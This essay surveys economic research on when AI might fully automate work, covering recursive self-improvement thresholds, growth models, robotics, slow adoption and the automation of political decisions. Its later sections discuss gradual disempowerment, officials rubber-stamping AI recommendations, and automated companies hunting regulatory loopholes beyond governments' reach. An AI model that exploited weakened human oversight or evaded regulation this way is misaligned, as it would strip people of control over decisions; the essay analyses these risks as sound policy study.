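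Investors seem to expect something close to complete automation within decades. The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose 17% above their offer price when trading began on 19 November 2026. But share prices reflect expected future use, and current use is small. Korinek, Jones and colleagues estimate in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026) that by mid-2026 AI could help with about 14% of the tasks in the US economy, and that people used it about one in ten times they did those tasks. Multiplying these shares gives 1.4% of all work.

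AI spending has plenty of room to grow, then, but it can't outpace the economy indefinitely. If it started at 1% of national output and doubled every year, it would exceed 60% after six years. Its growth would have to slow before that, unless AI makes the economy itself grow much faster.

### AI that speeds up AI research

The most dramatic forecasts depend on AI doing AI research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. According to ITHome's *Anthropic 内部调查*, a Chinese report on the company's August 2026 staff survey, the median employee expects AI to be able to do 95% of the work of developing a new model by the end of 2030.

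The 26% figure is hard to interpret. Anthropic decides what counts as leading, used its own models to make the ratings, and still has people supervising the work. Even with AI leading a quarter of the work, research could speed up by much less than a quarter if the rest takes as long as before and everything has to wait for it.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when this kind of help becomes a self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that progress keeps speeding up even if companies add no researchers or chips. They measure each link in the loop by an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that results from a 1% change in another. In their basic model, better algorithms affect the discovery of further improvements in two ways. They affect it directly, because earlier discoveries can make later ones easier or harder. They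 also produce more capable AI, which then helps with the research. The condition is:

direct effect + (effect of algorithms on AI capability × effect of AI capability on research) > 1

Suppose algorithms get 1% better in a year. If the next year's improvement is 1% bigger than this year's, progress continues at the same percentage rate. If the improvement grows by less than 1%, the rate falls, and if it grows by more, the rate rises.

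As an example with made-up numbers, if the direct effect is 0.3, the effect of algorithms on capability is 0.5, and the effect of capability on research is 1, the total is 0.3 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.8. This is below 1, so progress gradually slows unless the company keeps adding people or chips. If AI becomes twice as useful in research, the total rises to 0.3 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.3, and progress accelerates even without more people or chips. A moderate change in one of these effects can be enough to move the total above 1.

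Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the loop can sustain itself if each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, makes AI research at least 15% more productive. From the speed-ups that AI engineers report, they estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. By these estimates, the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, but it has been getting stronger. Both numbers are uncertain, and engineers may misjudge how much time AI saves them.

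Progress could continue even below 15%, because companies are still adding chips and AI can make research faster without making it accelerate indefinitely. But passing 15% wouldn't guarantee an explosion, since the loop could weaken again if it ran short of data, computing power for experiments, or human judgement about which experiments are worth running. Cunningham and colleagues also point out that AI might improve mainly at the narrow skills that AI research rewards. For example, an AI that is very good at making the next model cheaper to train may be no better at calming an angry customer in a grocery store.

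Tadepalli, a researcher at the governance institute GovAI, is somewhat more optimistic about the loop's strength. He says progress is needed in both capability, the share of research tasks AI can do at all, and efficiency, how much research it does with a given amount of computing. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, people still have to do the other 10%, which slows down the rest. If AI can do nearly every task but each copy needs a roomful of chips, a company can't run many copies.

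Tadepalli estimates that when total research effort doubles, capability doubles 3.45 times and efficiency doubles 1.07 times. Both numbers have to exceed one for the loop to be self-sustaining, and both have wide ranges that reach well below one. The loop became self-sustaining in 49% of his simulations across this uncertainty. The result depended mostly on the rate of efficiency progress, with the loop becoming self-sustaining in 0% of the fifth of simulations where it was slowest and 85% of the fifth where it was fastest.

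That 49% is probably too high as an overall probability, because Tadepalli leaves out possible shortages of computing power for training and experiments. His capability estimate also assumes that METR's horizons will continue to describe research tasks, including long ones that METR can't yet measure. Still, his result is fairly close to that of Cunningham and colleagues. Both suggest that AI research is near the threshold, and neither rules out crossing it soon.

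Newer evidence supports the idea that the loop is strengthening. According to The Business Times, METR reported in early November that Anthropic's models were improving almost twice as fast on certain benchmarks as a year before, and that more computing power couldn't explain the change. Largely because of this, the AI Futures Project brought its forecast dates forward by five months. But the newspaper's account is in an opinion column, and a speed-up at one company over one year could have other causes, such as better researchers or a few lucky discoveries.

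### From computers to robots

None of these trends involves machines doing physical work. Korinek and colleagues classify 62.4% of US workers as being in "cognitive" occupations, such as management, sales and office work, though these include nurses and others who do a lot of manual work. The remaining 37.6% are in occupations such as construction, cleaning, farming and transport. AI that could do every computer task would still leave people to do most of the work in this second group.

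AI systems that do research might solve robotics too. A company running a million AI engineers could try many more designs for hands, motors and control software than people could, and use the profits from office automation to pay for factories. This argument is reasonable, but it depends on a guess about how far thinking can replace building and testing. Korinek and colleagues find that AI's help with research in general adds well under 1% to labour productivity by 2030, even in their most extreme scenario, because the research still has to wait for physical tasks. They say this is likely to be a lower bound, since they leave out some of the feedback between research and automation. The estimate also covers only a few years. Thirty years would allow much more time to build laboratories and test robots, so slow progress by 2030 would be weak evidence about 2055.

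### How fast could an economy of machines grow?

If machines could do all the work, including making more machines, the economy could grow much faster. *The Economics of Transformative AI* describes labour as "the key bottleneck factor in production" today. A grocery that buys a second van gets little from it without a second driver, so each extra machine adds less than the last unless there are more people to use it. If the van drives itself and a robot loads it, a second van and robot can do as much as the first pair, so doubling the machines doubles the output.

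Growth in such an economy equals saving × (output ÷ capital) − depreciation, where saving is the share of output that people invest in new machines and depreciation is the share of machines that wear out each year. Suppose saving is 30%, depreciation is 10%, and machines worth $100 billion produce $100 billion of output a year. People then invest $30 billion, lose $10 billion to wear, and end the year with machines worth $120 billion. Output also grows 20% a year, so the economy doubles in less than four years and is about 38 times as big after twenty.

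Economic growth affects how soon full automation could happen because replacing the world's workers would take an enormous number of machines. Building them might take generations with ordinary growth, but it would take a couple of decades at most with 20% growth, even from a fairly small start.

The 20% growth rate depends mainly on the assumption that output equals capital, which means a machine produces output worth its own price in a year. In slides on monetary policy, the economist Anton Korinek gives the interest rate in a machine economy as output per unit of capital minus depreciation. With the numbers above, that is 90% a year, so the machines would have to be far more profitable than today's. In today's US economy, capital is worth about 3.5 times a year's output, according to Korinek and colleagues. With that ratio, 30% saving and 10% depreciation, growth would be 0.3 ÷ 3.5 − 0.1,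 or about −1.4%, because machines would wear out faster than people replaced them.

Today's capital includes houses and offices, so it isn't a fair guide to how productive robots and chips would be. A robot that cost $60,000 and did $60,000 of work a year after electricity costs would fit the assumption well. If robots kept getting cheaper, growth could exceed 20%. But robots might not become that productive or keep getting cheaper, and doubling the number of machines wouldn't by itself double the available land and minerals.

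The formula also can't show that full automation will happen, because it assumes that machines have already replaced labour everywhere. If people still have to do even a few essential jobs, those jobs can hold back the rest of the economy. Korinek's slides allow for something like this. They describe a booming machine economy alongside a human one in which "human touch" is the bottleneck.

### Three scenarios for 2030

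Korinek and colleagues, writing for Anthropic's research institute in September 2026, calculate how different rates of AI progress would affect the US economy by 2030. They divide work into tasks and make assumptions about how many of those tasks AI can do, how often people use it for them, and how often it works alone. They don't attach probabilities to their three scenarios or call them predictions.

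| By 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks that AI can help with or do | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those tasks' occurrences where people use AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work that involves AI (the two multiplied) | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Share of that AI work done without a person | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP compared with an economy without AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |

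In the extreme scenario, GDP grows by 15% a year by 2030. Workers' share of national income falls from 60% to 45%, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Cognitive wages end up 11.5% lower than they would have been without AI, while wages in other occupations are 34% higher, because the economy is richer and physical work still requires people. Those higher wages might last only until robots can do that work.

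Even this is a long way from full automation. AI does 90% of its 30% share alone, or 27% of all work, so people are still involved in almost three quarters. Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030 largely because they assume no rapid progress in robotics. The extreme scenario would also probably need AI that improves itself, according to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that such self-improvement can't yet sustain itself. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) cites the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas among those who doubt that growth will reach such levels.

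Anthropic's employees expect something even more extreme. In the August surveys by Sacher and colleagues, according to ITHome, employees' answers implied growth of 17.1% in 2030, compared with 5.4% for the US public's answers and actual growth of 2.2% last year. Most employees also expected US unemployment to exceed 12%. The two groups broadly agreed about what AI can do now, so their forecasts differ mainly because they expect different things from it next. Employees already report much larger gains from using AI, with 59% saying that a task takes a quarter of the time or less, compared with 26% of US adults who use AI at work.

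Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist and a co-author of the survey, thinks the company is about a year and a half ahead of the wider economy in using AI, which would make its employees' experience an early sign of what others will see. That may be true of other software companies, but the experience of Anthropic's employees is a poor guide to what will happen in a grocery or on a building site.

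So far, AI has had little effect on the labour market as a whole. Korinek and colleagues note that this fits both the modest scenario and the early stages of the extreme one, because almost all of the difference between them appears after 2027. According to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), Korinek expects the next year or two to show how fast capabilities, use and productivity are rising, although a recession or another shock could make the early signs hard to interpret.

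## What could delay full automation beyond that?

Even if AI keeps improving quickly, people could go on working for a long time. Robots may lag behind software, AI may lack the data to learn particular jobs, businesses may be slow to change, and customers may prefer people. A few tasks that machines can't do could hold back the whole economy. These obstacles leave very different amounts of work for people. If people keep only 1% of today's work for another century, full automation is a century away, but the economy will have changed enormously long before then. If they keep half of it, most people will still have jobs much like today's.

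### Weak links

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) traces much of the disagreement about AI and growth to "weak links", tasks that limit total output no matter how well everything else goes. For example, a grocery with perfect bookkeeping still sells nothing if nobody unloads the van.

Economists usually model this with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) formula:

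Y = (a₁y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + a₂y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + … )^(σ/(σ−1))

Here Y is total output, each y is how much of one task gets done, and each a is that task's weight. The weights add up to 1. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If the relative price of two tasks changes by 1%, the ratio in which businesses use them changes by σ%. When σ is below 1, the tasks are complements, and no amount of one can fully replace another.

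If σ is one half, both exponents equal −1 and the formula becomes much simpler:

Y = 1 ÷ (a₁/y₁ + a₂/y₂ + … )

Suppose an economy has ten equally important tasks, each with a weight of 0.1, and ten workers who each do one unit of a different task. Output is 1 ÷ (10 × 0.1) = 1. Machines then take over nine of the tasks.

- If the machines do ten times as much of each as the workers did, output is 1 ÷ (0.9/10 + 0.1), or about 5.3.
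- If the machines do unlimited amounts for free, the nine terms vanish and output is 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10.
- If the nine displaced workers also move to the remaining task, they and the tenth worker do ten units of it, and output is 1 ÷ (0.1/10) = 100.

Making 90% of tasks free raises output, but not without limit. Output grows tenfold if workers stay in their current tasks, or a hundredfold if they all move to the remaining 10%. The increase is probably closer to tenfold at first, because a bookkeeper needs time to retrain as an electrician, and closer to a hundredfold after a few decades.

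These numbers depend heavily on σ. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, prefer a value of 0.3, which would reduce the two multiples to about 2.7 and 27. They calculate that GDP would rise by only 18% if AI could supply unlimited amounts of a third of the US economy's work, roughly all its cognitive labour. But this calculation assumes displaced workers stay idle, so it is a poor guide to the long run.

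Jones and Tonetti estimated how fast automation has gone so far by asking ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in various industries and judge what share of them machines did in different years. Their figures for American private business as a whole are 33% in 1950 and 81% in 2023, so people's share of tasks fell from 67% to 19%, or about 1.7% a year. At that pace, people's share would take another 170 years to reach 1%. It would take 74 years at the computer industry's faster pace of about 4% a year.

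Jones and Tonetti expect the pace to increase, because automation helps people discover new ideas, which lead to more automation. They simulate two futures:

- **Machines improve as they have across private business.** Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be without any acceleration.
- **All machines improve as fast as computers have.** Growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and output becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. (Infinite output really means that the model has stopped being realistic.)

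*Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a post on the Bayesian Investor blog, argues that even the second future is too slow. It forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040, mainly because it predicts earlier automation.

The historical estimates are sensitive to ChatGPT's estimate of the pace of automation. If that was too high by a factor of two, the minimum gap by which machines improve faster than workers falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti also don't predict whether machines will ever do the last tasks. They try three assumptions: machines eventually do everything, people's share of tasks shrinks towards zero without reaching it, or people keep 3% of tasks forever. If machines improve as they have across private business, all three lead to nearly the same growth for the next 75 years, so we can't tell from past data which is right.

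### Can growth explode despite weak links?

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, reply that it can, if AI automates the remaining tasks fast enough. They model two feedback loops. Discoveries in one field help other fields, and higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if the two loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. In a simple simulation based on recent AI trends, output becomes infinite within six years of AI automating all software research and just 5% of research in other sectors.

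This reply is consistent with the worked example above, which holds the human share of tasks at 10%. If that share keeps shrinking, the constraint on output keeps weakening. With σ at one half, free machines, and displaced workers moving to the remaining human tasks, halving the human share quadruples output. If the share falls by 1.7% a year, its historical rate, it halves every 41 years and the economy grows by about 3.4% a year. If it halves every ten years, the economy grows by about 15% a year. Explosive growth requires the halving time to keep getting shorter.

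The two sides mostly disagree about speed. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that growth can't accelerate much until machines can do the vast majority of the "weak links", the tasks that limit overall output. For example, a computer can invert a matrix (a large table of numbers) almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. The six-year figure from Davidson and colleagues applies only if AI can do all of software research, including such decisions, which they assume from the start.

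Weak links also increase the reward for automating whatever is left. In the worked example, once nine tasks are free, people spend all their money on the tenth, although it began as a tenth of the economy. Every engineer and investor would then have a reason to work on that task. Trammell and Korinek, who reviewed the economics of AI that can do essentially all work, write that automating it could transform growth even if research is not automated.

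Weak links therefore delay much of the economic gain until machines can do the last few percent of tasks, but they don't protect most work from automation. They slow the automation of other work only indirectly, because an economy that grows more slowly has less to spend on research and machines.

### Bottleneck work and physical work

Which tasks are worth automating depends on which ones a growing economy needs more of. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) calls work a "bottleneck" if output can't keep growing unless people or machines do ever more of it, or if its value rises without limit. Likely examples are producing energy, delivering goods and doing science. He calls other work, such as crafts, hospitality and customer support, "supplementary" because the economy can keep growing without more of it. In the grocery, getting food onto the shelves is bottleneck work, while chatting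 at the till is probably supplementary.

Restrepo assumes that AI can do any kind of work with enough computing power and that computing power keeps growing, and from this he proves that machines will eventually do every kind of bottleneck work. Suppose people alone delivered goods while machines did more and more of everything else. The number of deliveries would stay fixed as other output grew, so an extra delivery would become increasingly valuable. At some point it would be worth paying for the computing power to have machines make deliveries too.

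Even after AI learns to do every job, a shortage of chips could delay full automation. Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at about 10^21 FLOP/s and that of a human brain at 10^16 to 10^18. If AI needed as much computing as a brain does, today's chips could replace only 1,000 to 100,000 people. Replacing a billion would take 10,000 to a million times as much capacity. Capacity grew about a thousandfold from 2007 until recently, so at the same pace this would take roughly 25 to 35 years. But AI may need far less computing than a brain for most jobs, and chip production could grow faster. Restrepo expects a gradual transition if chips are the limit, and a more abrupt one if chips are plentiful and algorithms are the limit.

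His proof also assumes that computers can control whatever machinery physical work requires. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, drops this assumption. Moravec's paradox is the observation that tasks people find easy, such as walking or picking up a cup, are often harder for machines than tasks people find difficult, such as mathematics. Bara supposes that machines can never do at least one essential physical task, and that cognitive and physical work each account for half of the economy, with an elasticity of 1 between them. Under these assumptions, workers keep half of all income permanently. If computing power grows 20% a year while the number and productivity of workers stay the same, output grows 10% a year.

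Robots could plausibly be expensive or clumsy for a long time, but it is hard to defend the claim that machines can *never* do some essential physical task. Bara suggests that robots may face limits on energy or reaction time, but human bodies do the same tasks on a few meals a day. Bara's estimates of the computing robots need mix total amounts with speeds, so we can't use them to predict how long robots will remain expensive or clumsy.

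Research on what robots can do gives some reason to expect a delay. *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (Larchenko, Zarin and Karnatak, 2025) describes the winning entry in the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, in which AI controlled a robot through 50 household tasks in a realistic simulation. The entry scored 26%, including partial credit for unfinished tasks. That was in late 2025, and newer systems may do much better, but a simulation leaves out many of the problems of a real kitchen, such as worn-out motors. Videos from robot companies are weaker evidence than contests like this, because a video of one successful attempt doesn't show how often the robot fails.

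Robots also take time to build. Suppose a good general-purpose robot went on sale, factories made a million in the first year, and the world needed a billion. Making them all would take ten years if production doubled every year, or about 22 years if it grew by 30% a year. Software has no comparable delay, although it still needs chips.

Over a third of US workers are in mainly physical occupations, so physical work is much more than the last 1%. Of all the limits on what machines are *able* to do, difficulty with physical work probably keeps the most work from being automated. But the delay seems more likely to last decades than centuries. A few physical jobs could take much longer to automate. Jones and Tonetti mention rewiring a renovated building and helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night.

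### Missing data and tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge could delay full automation. People learn it by doing a job and seldom write it down, so an AI trained on the internet won't have seen it. An experienced grocer, for example, knows which regular customers will accept a substitute brand and which suppliers deliver later than they promise.

*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which AI needs data specific to each task. People and machines produce that data by doing the task, so workers in effect train their replacements. Companies have started to produce this data deliberately, by recording how staff work and by building imitation offices, with email and chat programs, where AI can practise.

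In the basic version of the model, the amount of capital is fixed and data from one task doesn't help with any other. Whether machines eventually do everything depends on how easily one task can replace another (σ). If tasks are complements, the economy needs some of every task, so even tasks with little data keep producing more of it, and AI eventually learns them all. Weak links therefore help to complete automation in this model, although they slow growth in Jones and Tonetti's. If it is easy enough to replace one task with another, and extra data remains valuable enough, businesses may concentrate on tasks that AI already does well. The other tasks then never produce enough data for AI to learn them, so people keep doing them.

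Completing automation can take an extremely long time, though. Farboodi and colleagues find that people's share of tasks eventually falls as a power law, which is much slower than halving at regular intervals. For illustration, suppose the share is inversely proportional to time and reaches 10% after ten years. It then takes 100 years to reach 1% and 1,000 years to reach 0.1%. Machines can do these last tasks, but so inefficiently that hiring a person is cheaper.

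This slow tail depends on assuming that capital is fixed. When Farboodi and colleagues let people invest in more machines, growth explodes in finite time, even if tasks are strong complements and extra data quickly becomes less useful. The model also doesn't establish how much task-specific data AI needs. General-purpose language models already succeed at most of the text tasks that Mertens and colleagues tested across many occupations, which suggests they can do a fair amount without data from a particular employer.

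How well data from one job transfers to another could matter more than the few tasks that are slowest to automate. If driving data helps a robot to push a trolley, and pushing trolleys helps it to unload vans, automation can spread through the whole economy. If data transfers poorly, AI may quickly take over data-rich industries while people still do most of the work elsewhere. Missing data is therefore likely to delay the last few percent of tasks longest, but it could also delay a large part of the economy for a shorter time.

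### Slow adoption

Businesses often take a long time to adopt technology that already works. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will follow this pattern. They distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it, and getting people and organisations to adopt those products. Invention can progress very fast without speeding up adoption much. For example, when factories replaced steam engines with electric motors, the big gains came only decades later, after owners had rearranged their buildings and retrained their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, and people to spend a growing share of their work supervising and controlling it.

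In the US Census Bureau's regular survey of businesses, the share reporting that they use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). If the log-odds keep rising at this pace, the share will reach 90% in a little over nine years. This is only a rough guide, and using AI is a very low standard, since a company can meet it even if AI does little of its work.

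AI could spread faster than electric motors did. Most businesses already have the computers and internet connections it needs, and an AI that could learn a job as a new employee does would require less reorganisation. Founders can also design new companies around AI. A grocery chain designed this way could undercut existing shops, whose owners would then have to adapt or close. But hospitals and public offices face little of this competition, since they seldom close because a rival is cheaper.

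Slow adoption delays the automation of most work, including tasks that AI can already do well. It can't directly explain the late dates for full automation of labour (FAOL) in the AI Impacts surveys, because those dates are for when FAOL becomes feasible. But if AI learns jobs from data that businesses produce by using it, slow adoption would also delay feasibility by slowing AI's improvement. Adoption of a single technology has usually taken decades, so slow adoption alone is a weak argument for a delay of more than a century.

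### Work that people want done by people

In some jobs, being human seems to be part of the service. Few people would pay today's ticket prices to watch robots play professional football. People might also keep seeing a therapist or a priest even after a machine could say the same things.

Restrepo doubts that a preference for people would protect as much work as is commonly thought. He asks whether a patient would still insist on a human therapist if an AI could imitate the world's best, knew the patient perfectly, never got tired and was available at any hour. He also asks whether parents would refuse a much better diagnosis for a sick child because it lacked "the human touch". He treats the preference as a disadvantage that AI can overcome by being sufficiently better. This is convincing for medicine, where patients mainly want to get well, but less so for sport, where spectators want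 to see what people can do.

Still, Restrepo (who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council) thinks people may keep a lot of work permanently for a different reason. In his model, computing never becomes free, however much of it there is, because chips always have other uses. Suppose the computing needed to replace a musician could produce $100,000 worth of other things a year. As long as she earns less than that, her work isn't valuable enough to automate, and she keeps her job. If she earned more, it would be worth replacing her, so her pay can't rise above that level. Wages stop rising with output, and workers' share of total income falls towards zero even if millions of them still have jobs.

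How much work this would protect is largely a guess. Restrepo says his examples are only illustrations and the boundary will depend on what people in the future want. What people say they want may also be a poor guide, because many would give up a human cashier for a lower bill. If supplementary work did survive, displaced workers would probably move into it, so it could provide most of the remaining jobs but only a tiny share of output.

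Work that people prefer humans to do therefore probably delays only the last few percent of automation, measured by output, but it could delay that part forever. An economy could be extremely rich, with machines doing everything essential, and still not meet the strict definition of full automation because some people sing, coach or serve dinner for money. Such work wouldn't delay high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) or FAOL, because the AI Impacts questions exclude preferences for human workers.

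### Robin Hanson's case for a century or more

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, reached a late date by extrapolating from past progress rather than relying on any one of these obstacles. In a 2012 blog post, *AI Progress Estimate*, he described asking people who had worked in a field of AI for twenty years how far their field had moved towards human-level ability in that time. They typically answered 5–10%, and had noticed no acceleration. At that pace, reaching human level would take 200 to 400 years in total. Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away.

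Recent progress has badly weakened this argument. Grace and colleagues made much the same calculation from their 2023 survey and got a median projection of only 19 years. Hanson's sample was small and informal, and neither result is very reliable, because "5% of the way to human level" has no agreed meaning and people may judge the distance by whatever seems hard at the time. But someone who accepted Hanson's method in 2012 should now expect human-level AI much sooner.

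In *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis* (2020), Hanson and Keller Scholl also studied experts' ratings of how automated 832 types of US job were between 1999 and 2019. The features that made a job easy to automate hadn't changed, and they found no sign of a revolution in either the kind or the amount of automation. This is better evidence about the economy than researchers' impressions of their own fields, but the data end three years before ChatGPT, so they can't show whether language models have changed the trend.

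A more useful test of Hanson's view is how quickly people's share of tasks is shrinking. On Jones and Tonetti's figures, that share would have to shrink by almost 10% a year to fall from 19% to 1% within thirty years, nearly six times the historical pace. In the three scenarios of Korinek and colleagues, AI does 2%, 9% or 27% of US work by itself in 2030. That would reduce people's share by about 0.5%, 2.4% or 8% a year over four years. The two studies define tasks differently, so the comparison is rough. But the decline in the modest scenario would be slower than it has been since 1950, and even in the extreme one it would have to speed up a little to leave people with 1% of tasks in thirty years.

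## Will political decisions be automated too?

Political decisions could stay with people even if machines did all the other work, because being good at decisions doesn't give anyone the authority to make them. Central bankers may well set interest rates better than members of parliament would, but they can set them only because a legislature gave them that power. So even if AI made better decisions than ministers, it would not necessarily replace them.

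But formal authority gives people little control if they never use it. The main argument that machines will take over politics is that people will keep the power to overrule them but gradually stop using it, without anyone choosing this.

### From advice to routine approval

Suppose a benefits office uses AI to recommend which claims to grant, and an official must approve each recommendation. At first she handles twenty a day, reads every file and sometimes overrules the AI. The recommendations turn out well, so her manager raises the target to 400 a day, which leaves 72 seconds per file in an eight-hour day. If the AI is wrong in 1% of cases, she has to spot four mistakes among those 400 files. The AI now makes nearly all the decisions, even though she still has the authority to overrule it.

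Carl Shulman expects something similar even where the law requires a human decision. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, he predicts that people will "rubber stamp the decisions that are fed to them by their AI advisors". He points out that chief executives and politicians already sign documents their subordinates wrote. But ministers can also question civil servants and refuse to sign, and they do so when an issue matters to them. Rubber-stamping is more likely to become the norm for the thousands of small decisions that no minister sees.

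### Competition between firms

Shulman argues that companies will have strong reasons to let AI manage them. Managers are expensive and their decisions affect everyone else's work, so management will be one of the most profitable uses of AI once AI is good at it. While chips are scarce, companies will use them for the best-paid work first. So AI could manage a grocery chain while people still unload its vans.

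His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objects that companies may not want to replace a human chief executive, whose slowness would then limit how fast they could use AI. Shulman replies that shareholders won't accept this for long if AI-run companies earn much more. Wiblin adds that adoption could then speed up abruptly, because a company could let the AI work out how to use AI.

Competition could have this effect even if no manager changed their mind. Suppose human-run companies have 90% of a market and grow by 5% a year, while AI-run companies have 10% and grow by 15%. The AI-run companies would have about 41% of the market after twenty years and 81% after forty.

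Scott Alexander's 2016 Slate Star Codex essay *Ascended Economy?* takes this process to an extreme. He imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. It replaces its inventor with a design algorithm, its workers with robots and its chief executive with a program, and each step makes it more profitable. Then an automated investment fund buys its shares, and its customers become automated companies that need batteries for their trucks. If this happened everywhere, the economy could keep growing without serving any people.

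Alexander himself doubts that it would go this far. Companies are created to sell things to people, or to other companies that do, and he thinks that tracing ownership back through enough funds should always lead to human shareholders. Two companies could in theory trade steel and mining robots with each other forever, but nobody would have a reason to set this up, so it would have to happen by accident. He is more worried that if a hundred companies stand between a mine and the people it ultimately serves, and each slightly misjudges what the next one wants, the mine could end up doing something nobody wants. He also expects superintelligent AI to upset everything before such an economy has time to form.

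The essay adds that governments could lose control of economic decisions even if they never hand any over. Alexander thinks automated companies would search for loopholes in regulations much more skilfully than companies do now. Some might exist only as software spread across many countries, without an office to raid or a director to prosecute.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues extend the argument to governments in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They think governments serve their citizens for two reasons. Citizens vote, and, which they suspect may matter more, governments need people to pay taxes, fight in the army and staff the offices, and these people can refuse. If AI does most of the work and AI companies pay most of the taxes, the second reason disappears. They compare this with states that live on oil revenue, which can be less responsive to their citizens.

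Governments would have reasons to automate political decisions even if no AI sought power and no politician wanted to give it up. AI administration would be cheaper and faster, and a country that insisted on human officials might fall behind its rivals economically and militarily. Politicians would ask AI which laws to pass, how to draft them and what existing law means. Elections would continue, but the people overseeing the system might need more AI to understand what it was doing.

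Kulveit and colleagues also argue that fixing one part of the problem can make another worse. For example, a government could tax AI companies and give the money to people who have lost their jobs. Those people would then depend on the government for their income, but the government would no longer depend on their taxes.

The reasons they give are plausible, but governments seem to be under less pressure to automate than companies, because a badly run state can last for generations, while a company that loses money for a few years closes. Competition is probably strongest in defence, where a slow decision can lose a war, and much weaker in courts, schools and parliaments. The comparison with oil states isn't conclusive either, since Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. But Norway still taxes its citizens and needs them to work, so it is a much milder case than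 the one Kulveit and colleagues have in mind.

Their argument also depends on AI becoming able to replace people throughout government. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, identifies uninterrupted AI progress as an assumption they share. If some essential government work still needed people, for the same reasons that could delay automation elsewhere, officials and soldiers would keep some of their power to refuse.

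### Why people might keep the decisions

Many political questions have no single correct answer. AI might predict how much a clean-air law would raise electricity prices and how many lives it would save, but somebody still has to decide how much extra cost those lives justify. Even a government that could simulate every policy in advance would have to choose which results it wanted. People who lose a political argument usually accept the outcome because they had a say in it, and they may not accept a decision made by a machine.

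So far, voters have shown little interest in candidates who promise to govern with AI. Kayser-Bril's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* describes two. Andrew Gray got 99 of about 36,000 votes when he stood for the British parliament in 2023, and Victor Miller got 327 of 11,500 when he ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, in 2024. This is weak evidence, since unknown candidates usually do badly, and AI was much less capable then.

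People also want someone to hold responsible. Voters can remove a minister and a court can imprison one, but neither can hold a program to account in a comparable way. A company or public agency could accept liability for the program's decisions, but it would then have good reason to keep control over them.

Politicians' self-interest may be a bigger obstacle than either of these, because they would have to approve automating political decisions and would lose the most from it. Shareholders can dismiss a chief executive who refuses to delegate, but no one is in a similar position to make a parliament give up its powers.

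However, leaders have much more reason to protect their own power than anyone else's. Kulveit and colleagues note that AI systems, if people can control them, don't take bribes, build up rival power bases or refuse orders on principle. A president might therefore gladly replace officials and soldiers with AI while keeping the presidency. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) explores a future in which a small elite controls the AI and no longer needs everyone else's labour, so it has little reason to preserve democracy. Carvalho considers this outcome unlikely but catastrophic. People would still make the political decisions, but most citizens would have no more influence than if machines made them.

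### What the law requires

Some laws already limit automated decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Refusing someone a loan is a typical example. The right doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises the decision and includes safeguards. The last exception means a government can pass a law allowing it to automate its own decisions.

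A lot also depends on the word "solely", since an official who clicks "approve" after 72 seconds may not have made the decision in any real sense. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit-rating company, that calculating a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score, even though the lender formally makes the final choice.

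Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that build "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to stay alert to "automation bias", the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. The high-risk category includes many systems for assessing benefit claims, examining asylum applications and assisting judges.

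These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as those just mentioned, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

In September 2026, California banned employers from letting AI alone decide dismissals. The ban doesn't cover political decisions, but it raises the same difficulty as Article 22, because an employer might try to comply by having a manager sign whatever the AI recommends.

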